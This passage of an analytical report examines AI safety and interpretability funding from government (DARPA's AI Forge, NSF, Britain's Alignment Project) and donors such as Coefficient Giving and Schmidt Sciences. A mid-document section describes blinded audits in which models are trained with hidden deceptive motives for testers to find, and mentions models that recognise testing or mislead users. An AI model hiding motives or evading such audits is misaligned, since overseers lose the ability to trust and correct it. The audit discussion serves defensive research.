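Its grant does not replace that round. The Alignment Project paid 60 teams, many of them at universities and some new to the subject. Resolution will mostly employ its own researchers, and plans to hire experienced people who don't need close supervision. Its budget for grants to others is small, so researchers new to the subject who missed the 2025 deadline cannot expect much from it.

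Interpretability may gain a little more. Timaeus is known for applying singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks and similar models learn, to alignment. Resolution may also work on methods for finding out what a model knows from its internal mechanisms. Its broad plan also includes game theory and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the $160m is not an interpretability grant. Resolution has not said how it will divide the money.

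This may be an example of crowding in. The British government paid for AISI's Alignment Team, whose members worked with Timaeus, and the founders describe that experience as one reason for joining forces. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. After two years in government, he thought he had underestimated independent research. If his government job led him to found a nonprofit, it created something for a donor to fund. The philanthropic money came only later, as with public grants that train students.

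But Coefficient Giving was expanding its AI safety grants anyway, and might have given a similar sum to Timaeus or another group if AISI had never existed. The founders link their ambitions to the growth of philanthropic money and to recent advances that let AI systems do useful mathematical research, neither of which depends on a British grant programme.

The move can also count as a loss to government, because a donor-funded organisation has hired scarce researchers from a public body. Resolution pays much more than universities and nonprofits normally do, though it does not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It acknowledges that the field lacks experienced researchers and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage. Independent research gains if AISI replaces the people it lost with equally good researchers from AI companies. If AISI hires from other nonprofits instead,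 or cannot replace them, part of the $160m will have moved work from one employer to another.

Coefficient Giving's written case for the grant would show how much the public programme influenced the decision. The funder may have relied on the founders' record at AISI, or it may have judged their research plan alone. It may also have considered the second round, which AISI had not yet publicly withdrawn in March. If it expected that round to go ahead, it had a reason to leave university researchers to the government and fund a single large organisation instead. In that case, those researchers have since lost the public grants it expected them to have.

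## What the US AI Forge programme funds and what it leaves to donors

AI Forge pays American universities for one-year research projects on problems that matter to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Interpretability is one of its main subjects. Nonprofits, foreign universities and independent researchers cannot lead a project, so they still depend mostly on donors. DARPA appears to have announced no awards by early December 2026, so the programme's rules and research agenda are the best evidence of where its money will go.

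### From a policy clause to a research programme

AI Forge began as one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's June 2026 research agenda, the plan called for DARPA to lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control of AI systems, and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack). At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the research problems.

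DARPA published 15 problems on 1 June, five in each subject, and asked universities what they could contribute. Nearly 130 replied. The agency argued in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that private industry neglects these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

*AI Forge*, the programme's website, run by the company GovSignals, lists the first round of applications as closed. In late August the site showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. New calls should follow about every six months.

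The only public figure for the US AI Forge budget is $40m, from a Department of War release about joint work with NSF, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release probably dates from 8 October 2026, the day of the administration's science summit, described in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). It does not specify how many years the $40m covers or each agency's share.

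Projects could receive at most $1.5m each in the first round. At that size, $40m would fund 26 projects if none of it were spent on administration or computing. DARPA told universities to expect "several" awards a year. If that means six, the projects would cost up to $9m a year and the money would last more than four years.

If a third of that goes to interpretability, the field would receive about $3m a year. Even if donors withdrew a dollar for every public dollar, the loss would equal only about 0.3% of the $1bn forecast for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2026. Donors could do more damage by basing their cuts on the $40m headline figure, or by withdrawing money before any university has been paid.

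### The five interpretability problems

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. It wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people can use in their work, for example when an officer is deciding whether to trust a system's advice. Only some of the five problems require examining the model's internals.

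| Problem | What DARPA wants | Studies the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Yes |
| Failures after many steps | Trace a failure to an earlier event, using only the system's observable behaviour | No |
| Automated explanation | Build software that explains a model to different kinds of user and keeps checking that the explanations are true | Partly |
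| AI agents | Reconstruct why a system that acts by itself chose its goals, plans and tools | Partly |
| Scientific discovery | Judge whether an AI system's research is correct when it knows more than human experts | Mostly not |

Causal explanation is the area closest to the centre of interpretability research. Many current methods show only that a pattern in a model's activations accompanies a behaviour. For example, a pattern might appear whenever a model refuses a request, without causing the refusal. To test this, a researcher can change the pattern and see whether the model still refuses. DARPA wants causal claims that pass tests like this in working systems, where a model's internal logic may shift during use. It also hopes researchers can use the same tools to extract ideas that people have not yet had from models trained on scientific data.

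DARPA also wants tools for tracing failures that develop over many steps. For example, an AI agent might misread a file early in a task and cause damage hours later. The tools would monitor such systems and keep reliable records, so that investigators could find the cause without access to the model's internals. This work could be valuable for safety, but donors who fund the study of neural networks' inner workings should not count it as money for the same field.

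DARPA warns that automated explanation software could produce fluent accounts that are wrong and that people trust too much. Anthropic's method of describing activations in words already produces some descriptions with made-up claims. Anthropic's work on this method also weakens DARPA's argument that industry neglects these problems. Companies also have a commercial reason to understand the agents they sell.

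The agenda has since changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a fourth subject, AI Assurance, and only two interpretability problems: predicting failures early and establishing what caused them. These could cover much of the earlier work on causes and agents, but both concern failures, so research into how a model does something correctly fits less clearly. If the four subjects received equal shares of the $40m, interpretability would get $10m, compared with about $13m with three subjects.

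### Who can apply

A university first submits a five-page summary of its idea. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme, passes the summaries to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. It presumably represents the 13 government sponsors listed in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Eleven are military or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command, and the other two are NSF and CAISI.

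| Rule | Whom it excludes | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Only US universities and military academies can lead | Nonprofits, companies, foreign universities, independent researchers | Work for a university as a subcontractor or consultant, with approval |
| One proposal per university in each round | Other teams at the same university | Join another university's proposal |
| Lead and co-lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents | Foreign professors on work visas | Serve as a researcher or technical lead |
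| Projects last 12 months | Research that needs several years | None stated |
| Budgets could not exceed $1.5m in the first round | Very large teams | Computing does not count towards the limit |
| Teams should release results under a permissive open-source licence | Teams that want to keep exclusive rights | None stated |

The limit of one proposal per university is severe for those with several strong AI groups, although their researchers can still join any number of proposals led elsewhere. Berkeley or MIT must choose a single team and a single problem, and may pass over an interpretability group for one that works on cyberattacks. The council would then never see a proposal that might have beaten most of those from other universities. A donor could ask these universities which teams they held back.

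The citizenship rule affects teams as well as their leaders. A foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa can be a project's technical lead, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit extra forms and get government approval before taking part in the pitch phase. In a field with many foreign doctoral students, this could deter some professors from applying.

The 12-month limit may shape what researchers propose more than any other rule. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities about their capabilities, described fast projects costing from $750,000 to $3m or more. The agency later set a lower maximum, but it is still generous for one year. The largest Schmidt Sciences interpretability grant is $1m, so a team that spreads it over three years has about $333,000 a year, less than a quarter of what AI Forge could provide. But the Schmidt Sciences grant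 can support a doctoral student for most of a thesis, while a professor who hires four researchers with AI Forge money has to find their salaries elsewhere after the first year.

A donor could pay those salaries, in which case a public grant would attract philanthropic money, because the donor could support a trained team with results to show. The grant could also draw people away from work donors were already funding, since the lead investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project for the whole year.

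Donors have no formal place in AI Forge. Its forum consists of universities, AI companies and government, and DARPA says it aims to create ways for the companies to invest in this research. The programme is therefore designed to attract corporate money. It is unclear whether a donor's contribution could help a team win. When applicants ask if they must bring outside money, GovSignals refers them to the evaluation criteria. NSF, by contrast, barred voluntary contributions in the programme it ran with Open Philanthropy.

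The open-source rule works in donors' favour. Anyone can build on the published methods, including a foreign nonprofit that could not have applied.

### Shared tools from NSF

NSF also supports interpretability through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University. The project runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers experiment remotely on the models' internals. In 2024 the university announced a $9m NSF grant for it, enough to fund six AI Forge projects at the first-round limit.

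A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, using the project's free software. The program might record the activations at one layer of a model, replace some of them, and let the model finish its answer. The service runs these steps on a model it has already loaded and returns the results. Several researchers can share the same running model, so a small team can test an idea on a model with hundreds of billions of weights without renting dozens of processors.

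AI Forge mostly pays for researchers' time on particular problems. The Fabric is shared computing that makes other people's work more productive. If the economic theory is right, shared computing of this kind is more likely than AI Forge to attract donations.

Neither programme clearly gives researchers the access they need to the leading commercial models. The Fabric works with open models. AI Forge promises universities access to the most advanced models, but in the first round it asked them to estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they would need. Credits normally pay for a model's output, not its activations. If companies in the forum offered university teams more than that, AI Forge would be worth much more to interpretability researchers than its budget suggests.

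### What the rules leave out

Work that AI Forge excludes may still have other sources of money. An interpretability nonprofit cannot lead a project, but it could work under a university as a subcontractor. Britain's Alignment Project has supported nonprofits and researchers abroad. NSF has also announced $1.5bn over ten years for X-Labs, independent research teams outside traditional institutions. Independent organisations can therefore seek some American public money, though X-Labs is not specifically for interpretability.

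Independent researchers and small foreign groups have fewer funding options. A university has little reason to seek approval for a subcontractor who wants $50,000 to try one idea, and administering a grant that small would cost a government agency a large fraction of the grant itself. Donors can make grants of this size quickly, as Manifund did for Timaeus in 2023.

Despite its military purpose, the agenda includes central problems in AI safety. DARPA asks for research on models whose learned goals differ from their operators' intentions, agents that recognise when they are being tested, and software enclosures for agents that cannot be trusted. A method for finding deception in a military planning system would probably also be useful for a commercial chatbot.

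The programme is poorly suited to other harms. Schmidt Sciences is particularly interested in models that defer too much to their users (sycophancy) or knowingly give them bad advice. A chatbot that encourages a sick person to stop taking medicine is a serious problem, but a council of defence officials has little reason to choose this problem over the failure of a weapon. Some researchers may also refuse to work for the armed forces on any project, so donors who want them in the field will have to fund them.

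Research that takes several years is harder to fund because the funder must be willing to wait for results. Companies once did much of this research, but they have become less willing to wait.

### Whether Anthropic's change of priorities opens a gap

Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks fully to work that can pay off within 18 months, following a similar change at Google DeepMind. AI Forge offers 12-month projects, so three of the field's largest backers now favour quick results. A university team that wants to spend four years studying how networks store and combine concepts will struggle to get support from any of them.

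Whether donors should fund this work depends on why Anthropic moved away from it. A company might abandon research because the benefits would go mainly to others, or because it needs usable tools before its next model is ready. In either case, good research would be left without a funder. But Anthropic's team also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, even with full access to the company's own models and far more computing than a university has. If the problem is too hard at present, outside researchers funded by donors would fail too, with less access and less computing.

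If a team needs a year to explain a network with one million weights, and the work grows in proportion to size, a network with one billion weights would take 1,000 years. Fully explaining a modern model is plausible only if researchers can automate most of the work or find general rules that cover many parts of a network at once. A donor could therefore fund work on small networks first, and on larger ones only if the effort per weight falls sharply. Such an experiment does not require access to Claude.

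The decision should also depend on when donors expect the most dangerous AI systems to arrive. Donors who expect them within three years have the same reason as Anthropic to prefer quick results, while those who think they could take 15 years have time to fund students' training and wait for basic science.

There is probably a modest gap. Anthropic is continuing some basic research, and NSF's ordinary grants can support university research for several years. The change may even make a donor's money go further if researchers who prefer slower work leave the companies and become easier to hire.

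### What it takes to check an interpretability claim

A developer might announce that it has inspected a new model's activations and found no sign of a hidden motive. Outsiders could not tell from this whether the model has no such motive or the tool missed it. Independent verification would address this problem, and it is a strong candidate for philanthropic funding because developers have little incentive to pay for tests that could embarrass them. A convincing check needs access to the model, a known answer hidden from the testers, and someone else to repeat the work.

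A tester who can see only a model's output can check whether an interpretability tool correctly predicted the model's behavior. To check the tool's explanation of that behavior, the tester has to read the model's activations and change some of them. The tester also needs the tool and the same version of the model that customers use, because retraining can alter the mechanisms the tool was built to read.

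The hidden answer is necessary because an explanation can be convincing but wrong. Researchers usually create the hidden answer by training a model to behave badly in a particular way, then giving the model to testers who do not know what it was trained to do. Anthropic, for example, gave a model a secret motive and asked an auditor to find it. Testers should also receive ordinary models, because otherwise a tool that labels every model deceptive would get a perfect score.

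Schmidt Sciences has built a contest around this idea. In blinded contests of this kind, the red team prepares the deceptive behaviour and keeps the answer secret, and the blue team searches for it with whatever tools it thinks will work. Nonprofits can take part in the Schmidt Sciences contest, although they cannot lead an AI Forge project. The teams will publish papers on the results.

A good contest score can overstate how well a tool would work in practice. For example, a tool might flag 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. In a contest with 100 of each, 90 of its 95 alarms would be correct. But if only ten models in 1,000 are deceptive, it would catch nine of them and also flag about 50 honest ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. Contest organisers should therefore report false alarms separately from successful detections.

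A contest also needs enough test models to distinguish a good tool from lucky guessing. A blue team that guesses which model in each pair is deceptive has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 80% right with ten pairs, but only a 0.6% chance with 20. Someone has to train each of those models, so a more reliable contest costs more to run.

Even a well-run contest tests for behaviour that people planted. Deception that develops by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network and be easier or harder to find. Testers can reduce this problem by using several training methods, but nobody can yet produce a set of naturally deceptive models with known answers.

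Replication is cheaper, and little of it needs a company's permission. Another team could take one of the open models for which Anthropic has released its description method, give it a new secret motive and repeat the audit. Anthropic found success rates of about 13% with the descriptions and 3% without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that, a team would need about 115 attempts of each kind. It should spread them over several models and motives, because 230 attempts on a single model could only show that the method works on that model.

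Academic careers reward new methods more than repeated tests of old ones, and AI Forge asks universities for breakthroughs. A donor could make a noticeable difference by funding such tests with a few grants of the size Schmidt Sciences already offers.

### Donors or government as the paymaster

Governments are more likely than foundations to get access to the most advanced models. Leading developers have let CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release. An official evaluator can employ people with security clearances, test for dangers that would be unwise to discuss in public, and promise to protect trade secrets. Legislators could also require developers to provide access.

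But access before release does not necessarily include activations, and an agency that has promised secrecy may be unable to publish enough for others to check its work. Governments also have their own interests. The Department of War wants to use commercial AI systems, so its officials could be reluctant to publicise faults in a system they have already bought.

AI Forge gives the companies some influence over how this kind of testing develops. Eight of them helped to choose its research problems, and DARPA warned universities in its request for information that company representatives might read their submissions. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA offers AI companies the chance to help shape "the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". It makes sense to involve them because they know their models best and can provide access. University teams would still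 be independent in the sense that no developer employs or controls them. But a company that helps to design the tests could steer them towards things its models do well.

The programme may nevertheless take over some work that donors would otherwise fund. Several of its problems already concern tests that predict how a system will behave in use, and AI Assurance is now a separate subject. This research should produce better methods for checking AI systems, but a separate team would still have to use those methods to test what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI has claimed about a particular model. AI Forge's rules do not commit it to paying for that testing.

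Donors can fund such a team at a nonprofit in any country and let it publish whatever it finds. But donors have conflicts of interest too. Some owe their wealth to shares in AI companies. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, has invested in Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and could benefit if the contest showed that such tools can reliably detect deception. There is no evidence that this has influenced the contest, and its blinded design makes favouritism harder. A funder could still influence the choice of tasks or decline to support a follow-up after an unwelcome result.

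Whoever pays, these problems would be limited if someone with no stake in the result kept the answers, the testers published their method before starting, and the funder could not delay or stop publication. Money from several donors with different investments would also help, because no single donor could then end the work by withdrawing.

Replications and contests on open models can start now, but a donor who wants to check claims about a closed model should begin with a small grant for planning and negotiation, in case the developer refuses access. The donor could release the rest once the developer has agreed in writing to provide the activations, the tool and the right to publish. If the developer will admit only a government evaluator, the donor could instead pay outside researchers to prepare test models with hidden behaviour. The evaluator could use these models to find out how much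 its tools miss.

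## What AI safety donors did after governments entered

Donors have given much more to AI safety since governments began to fund it. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, more than tripled its spending on technical safety research in 2025, the same year that Britain launched the Alignment Project and the White House published the plan that led to AI Forge. But Coefficient Giving had begun to expand before either announcement, and its stated reasons have little to do with government. It is hard to tell from its records how much of the new money went to interpretability.

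### Grants for interpretability

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a number of modest grants specifically for interpretability, including several to David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. It gave the laboratory $562,128 in November 2022 for two years of research on large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher in September 2023, and its *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* lists a further $1,095,017 over two years.

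The 2024 grant was almost twice the size of the 2022 grant and came in the same year as NSF's $9m for the university's National Deep Inference Fabric. Shared computing may have made Bau's research more attractive to a donor, as economic theory suggests it could. But the 2022 grant was due to run out in 2024, so the new one may have been an ordinary renewal. The donor also may not have known about NSF's award when it decided, because the two 2024 awards came so close together.

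Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1m for research into whether language models form an internal picture of their users. Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records, dates that award to January 2024 in *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Its *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* lists $100,000 in March 2023 for work on a more interpretable kind of neural network. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* lists $737,000 in September 2024, and Good Ventures' *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* lists $30,000 in March 2025 for an online course.

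The table adds up these grants by year of award and sets them beside the public programmes that began in the same year.

| Year | Interpretability grants | Public programmes that began |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.56m | |
| 2023 | $0.22m | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| 2024 | $2.83m | National Deep Inference Fabric; Safeguarded AI in Britain |
| 2025 | $0.03m | The Alignment Project; America's AI Action Plan |
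| 2026 | No figure | AI Forge |

These totals are minimums because they leave out an earlier grant to Bau in April 2022 and two awards of uncertain date. Good Ventures lists one of these awards, $743,500 to Stanford, and Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* lists the other, $230,000 to Leap Labs.

The sharp drop in interpretability grants in the table almost certainly does not reflect crowding out, even though it coincides with governments' entry. The one grant in 2025 came in March, four months before the British and American announcements, and the two-year grants from 2024 were still paying for research. From 2025 the donor also supported interpretability through a much broader call, and a grant from that call need not have "interpretability" in its title.

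Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* put seven of its 21 research areas under "model transparency", including probes that monitor a model's activations, small models that are easier to study, and benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods. Only one of the seven, on practical uses, was among the eight areas the donor was most eager to fund. Open Philanthropy explained that real-world applications of interpretability had so far been limited.

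Interpretability would have received a third of the planned $40m, or about $13m, if the donor divided the money in proportion to the number of areas, and an eighth, or $5m, if it counted only its favourite areas. Both rules are crude, but either would put interpretability funding in 2025 well above the amount in the table. To determine the actual amount, someone would have to classify the grants by what the researchers did with the money.

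The call closed to most applicants on 15 April 2025, so neither the Alignment Project nor the American plan can have prompted the call. They could have influenced some of the awards, because the donor was still considering proposals in August and September.

### AI safety as a share of the total

Coefficient Giving's total is a poor guide to its AI safety funding because it includes malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and other causes. It directed over $1bn in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and by September 2026 it was on track to give away about $2bn that year. Berger gives separate figures for technical AI safety research, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures for a wider category that adds security and fieldbuilding, such as training new researchers. The table is in millions of dollars.

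| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | 46 | 157 | No figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 so far |
| All causes | No figure | Over 1,000 | About 2,000 expected |

The wider AI category made up about a third of the total in 2025 and should make up about half in 2026. These figures are commitments, many of which will pay for several years of work. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is to receive more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68m over three years. Recipients' yearly spending will therefore rise more slowly than the commitments in the table.

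Schmidt Sciences gives far less. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 27 AI safety grants totalling $10m in 2025 and estimates $20m for 2026. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5m per project in a general call on trustworthy AI that closed in May 2026, and ran a separate pilot for interpretability. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* limits the pilot to research with a clear use against deceptive behaviour, and asks for tools that outperform methods that don't need access to a model's weights. The foundation launched the pilot after the White House had made interpretability a priority, but its stated reason is that language models now commonly mislead their users.

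### Was public money ever larger?

Transformer reported that Open Philanthropy gave only about $12m to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. If that figure is right, Britain's first £15m (about $20m) for the Alignment Project was more than the field's main donor gave to this work in that year.

A separate count, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, supports the $12m figure. It uses a copy of the donor's grant database downloaded before the end of 2024 and sorts the grants mostly by name. Technical safety had received $28m by the time of the download, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. The other technical safety grants were projected to total $10.8m for the full year.

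Open Philanthropy's own account, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gives a higher figure. It puts technical safety at roughly $50m, about half of it for benchmarks, which leaves around $25m for other work. Berger later put the total at $46m, which would leave about $21m. Part of the gap may come from the database, which generally omits money that Open Philanthropy directed on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures. Some of the non-benchmark money may also have gone to work that Transformer would not count as alignment or oversight.

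Transformer's estimate is reasonable for a narrow category, but it makes philanthropy look smaller than it was. All technical safety grants in 2024 came to more than twice Britain's first £15m, and those in 2025 to nearly eight times as much. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352m to its wider AI category, over four times the headline budgets of the Alignment Project and AI Forge combined. Safeguarded AI, probably Britain's largest programme in the area, is also small by comparison, at £59m ($79m) by Transformer's valuation.

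The database count also shows a steep fall before the recent growth. Excluding evaluations, technical safety grants fell from $62.1m in 2022 to $43.4m in 2023 and then to the projected $10.8m. NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy began during this decline, but the $51m fall was more than twice the programme's entire planned budget, so even complete crowding out could not explain all of it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that it had spent too slowly, and attributed this to difficulty hiring senior specialists and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, also wrote that a shortage of staff had held the work back, and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. These explanations are fairly credible because organisations seldom gain by admitting such things.

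### The reasons donors give

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview published on the news site Semafor, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that government would not move as fast as philanthropy in creating safeguards for AI, and that public AI safety institutes had found it hard to keep staff. Donors could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and regulators might later hire the people donors had trained.

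Some evidence supports the point about speed. The Alignment Project announced its winners five months after its application deadline. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, although judging one proposal is much easier than judging 800 applicants. Philanthropy is partly responsible for the staffing problem, because Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution will help pay people who left the British institute.

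Berger's reasons imply that public money is a weak substitute for philanthropic money, which would limit crowding out. Berger named no public programme that had led Coefficient Giving to give more, so these reasons don't imply crowding in. Smith had also asked whether groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and a donor has an interest in saying they would not.

Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving and, with Dustin Moskovitz, funds much of its work, argues in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that governments have to justify their spending to voters, while donors can support unproven research that may take decades. In interpretability, this argument supports funding slow basic science more than funding tools that an agency could use next year.

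Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, tractable and neglected. This could produce crowding out, because a cause becomes less neglected when government pays for it. When Smith asked about American democracy, Berger said Coefficient Giving does not spend more on it partly because it is less neglected. Public budgets for interpretability may still be too small to have this effect. If so, the absence of displacement so far is weak evidence that a tenfold increase would not cause any.

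In at least one case, a public body gave philanthropy something new to support. Arcadia Impact, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised software engineers to design tests for the UK AI Security Institute and build part of its testing platform. Donors could not have supported that exact work without a public institute to receive it, but they might have paid the same engineers to write tests for someone else, so it is uncertain whether total giving increased.

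Coefficient Giving attributes its growth in 2026 to faster AI progress, the wish to prepare organisations for an expected wave of new donations, and quicker approvals. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its account does not mention public research programmes. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. DARPA published its AI Forge agenda in June, and the record commitments came in August. From those dates alone, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI Forge caused the increase.

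### FAR.AI and its several funders

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems and sometimes interpretability, may be an example of funders attracting one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body supports. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a team to develop, among other things, ways to verify developers' safety claims.

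Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money FAR.AI announced. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a grant of $28.7m over three years from Coefficient Giving in September 2025, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records $6.65m over two years in April 2025. The two grants total $35.3m. FAR.AI's announcement may not have included all of this, but the September grant alone would make up at least 70% of any total between $30m and $40m.

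FAR.AI argues that diversified funding will help it survive changes in the funding environment. The other four supporters could help only if they could replace Coefficient Giving, a much larger donor. At the planned rates, Coefficient Giving's two grants provide about $12.9m a year while both are running, more than the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says Schmidt Sciences gave to all its AI safety grantees in 2025.

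None of the five named supporters is a government agency, so this is not a case of donors following a public grant. A single donor that was already expanding accounts for most of the sharp rise in FAR.AI's income. The rise could still give the impression that donors followed government money, because public programmes were starting at the time and several funders appeared on one list.

### Why the totals cannot show crowding in

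Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose by $111m between 2024 and 2025, while Britain's new fund began with about $20m. Dividing one by the other suggests that each public dollar attracted $5.55 from a single donor. The same figures are also compatible with heavy displacement. If each public dollar had displaced 50 cents, the donor would have cut $10m and its grants would otherwise have risen by $121m. The apparent effect is the true effect plus the growth that would have happened anyway, per public dollar:

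−0.50 + 121/20 = 5.55

Adding up the grants, however carefully, cannot separate the two terms, because the second depends on what the donor would have done without the fund. The totals also grew so much that even complete displacement of the $20m would be hard to see in them.

One obvious source of that growth is faster AI progress, which raises both public and private budgets. It also made some safety experiments possible. Berger writes that better models made practical research more useful, which is why Open Philanthropy issued its 2025 call.

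New wealth also affects how much donors give. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will go from no AI safety grants in 2025 to $250m in 2026. It forecasts a rise from $60m to $350m for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, and a fall from $35m to about $30m for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three could see the same public programmes, so most of the difference between them must have another cause.

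Corporate spending can raise grant totals without producing more research. Some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more money for salaries and computing, so part of the growth in its grants may only cover higher pay.

Coefficient Giving multiplied its biosecurity grants by 2.2 between 2024 and 2025, and grants in its wider AI safety category by 2.1. The Alignment Project does not fund pandemic preparedness, so if it had strongly attracted Coefficient Giving's money, AI safety grants should have grown faster than biosecurity grants. Their similar growth points to a general expansion. This comparison is rough and imperfect because advances in AI also make engineered pandemics a greater concern, and governments have changed their biosecurity policies too.

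### A comparison that could isolate the effect

AI Forge's rules offer a better test because they let American universities lead projects but exclude nonprofits and foreign universities. A researcher could compare how donations to eligible and ineligible interpretability groups changed after the programme opened, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Faster AI progress should affect both kinds of group, so the difference between their changes would be closer to the programme's own effect.

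Suppose donors first give each group $400,000 a year, and the average then rises to $550,000 for eligible groups and $850,000 for ineligible ones. The increases are $150,000 and $450,000, so eligible groups appear to receive an average of $300,000 a year less from donors than they would have without AI Forge.

But that figure would be misleading if donors had moved money between the groups. For example, donors might have given every group an extra $300,000 without the programme, but shifted $150,000 from each eligible group to an ineligible one because of it. If there were as many eligible groups as ineligible ones, interpretability research would have lost no funding overall. The comparison would count the shift twice, as a loss to eligible groups and as a gain to ineligible ones. A researcher would therefore also need to know donors' total interpretability budgets and why they moved the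 money.

Nonprofits may be a bad comparison because Coefficient Giving has been making very large grants to organisations such as Redwood, and would probably have done so without AI Forge. Foreign universities are more like American ones, but British and Canadian programmes support some of them. Comparing teams within the same American university may be better. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, so a researcher could compare the team it chose with a similar team it did not. The university would probably choose its stronger team, so the comparison would have to account for the donations each team received in earlier years.

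That earlier period should end before July 2025, when the White House announced its plans, because donors might have reacted to the announcement before DARPA paid anyone. DARPA does not seem to have made any awards yet, so evidence of how donors respond to actual grants will not be available until at least 2027.

The small number of groups also makes an effect hard to detect. If the yearly change in a group's donations has a standard deviation of $1m, a study would need about 175 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a $300,000 difference in the average change. With a standard deviation of $500,000, it would need about 44. Interpretability may have enough university teams for the smaller study, but probably not for the larger one.

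Schmidt Sciences could run a cheaper version with its own applications. Its interpretability call, open to universities and nonprofits around the world, closed on 26 May 2026, six days before DARPA published the AI Forge problems. The foundation has said that good results from the pilot could lead to a much larger investment. If it holds a second call, it could check whether American universities apply less often or ask for less money, and whether reviewers become less willing to support them at the same quality score. This would show whether a drop in funding came from fewer applications or from the donor pulling back. Outsiders could verify the result only if the foundation also released anonymised records of the proposals it rejected.

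## How reliable public budgets and private commitments have been

A donor who doubts that government will keep paying has a reason to stay in a field after public money arrives. There are recent grounds for that doubt in the United States, where the NSF has ended grants midway since 2025 and held back research money that Congress provided. But donors have broken promises too, as when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022. AI safety philanthropy also increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies whose systems its grantees examine.

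### Grants that NSF ended early

In spring 2025 NSF announced new priorities and ended many grants that did not fit them. By 21 May it had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4bn, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). About two thirds of the money was for science education and another 7% for the social and behavioural sciences. The remaining money, roughly $400m, was for all other subjects, including computer science.

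The $1.4bn is the full value of the grants, and researchers had already spent some of it. The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (2025) also reported 420 reinstatements against nearly 2,000 terminations. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) puts the money that NSF never paid out at $693m, about half of the $1.4bn.

NSF used to make more than 10,000 grants a year. If they lasted three years on average, about 30,000 were under way, and NSF ended fewer than 7% of them. Most researchers therefore kept their funding, but those who lost it could have done little to prevent this. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) says that the agency did not accuse these researchers of any failing and would not consider appeals.

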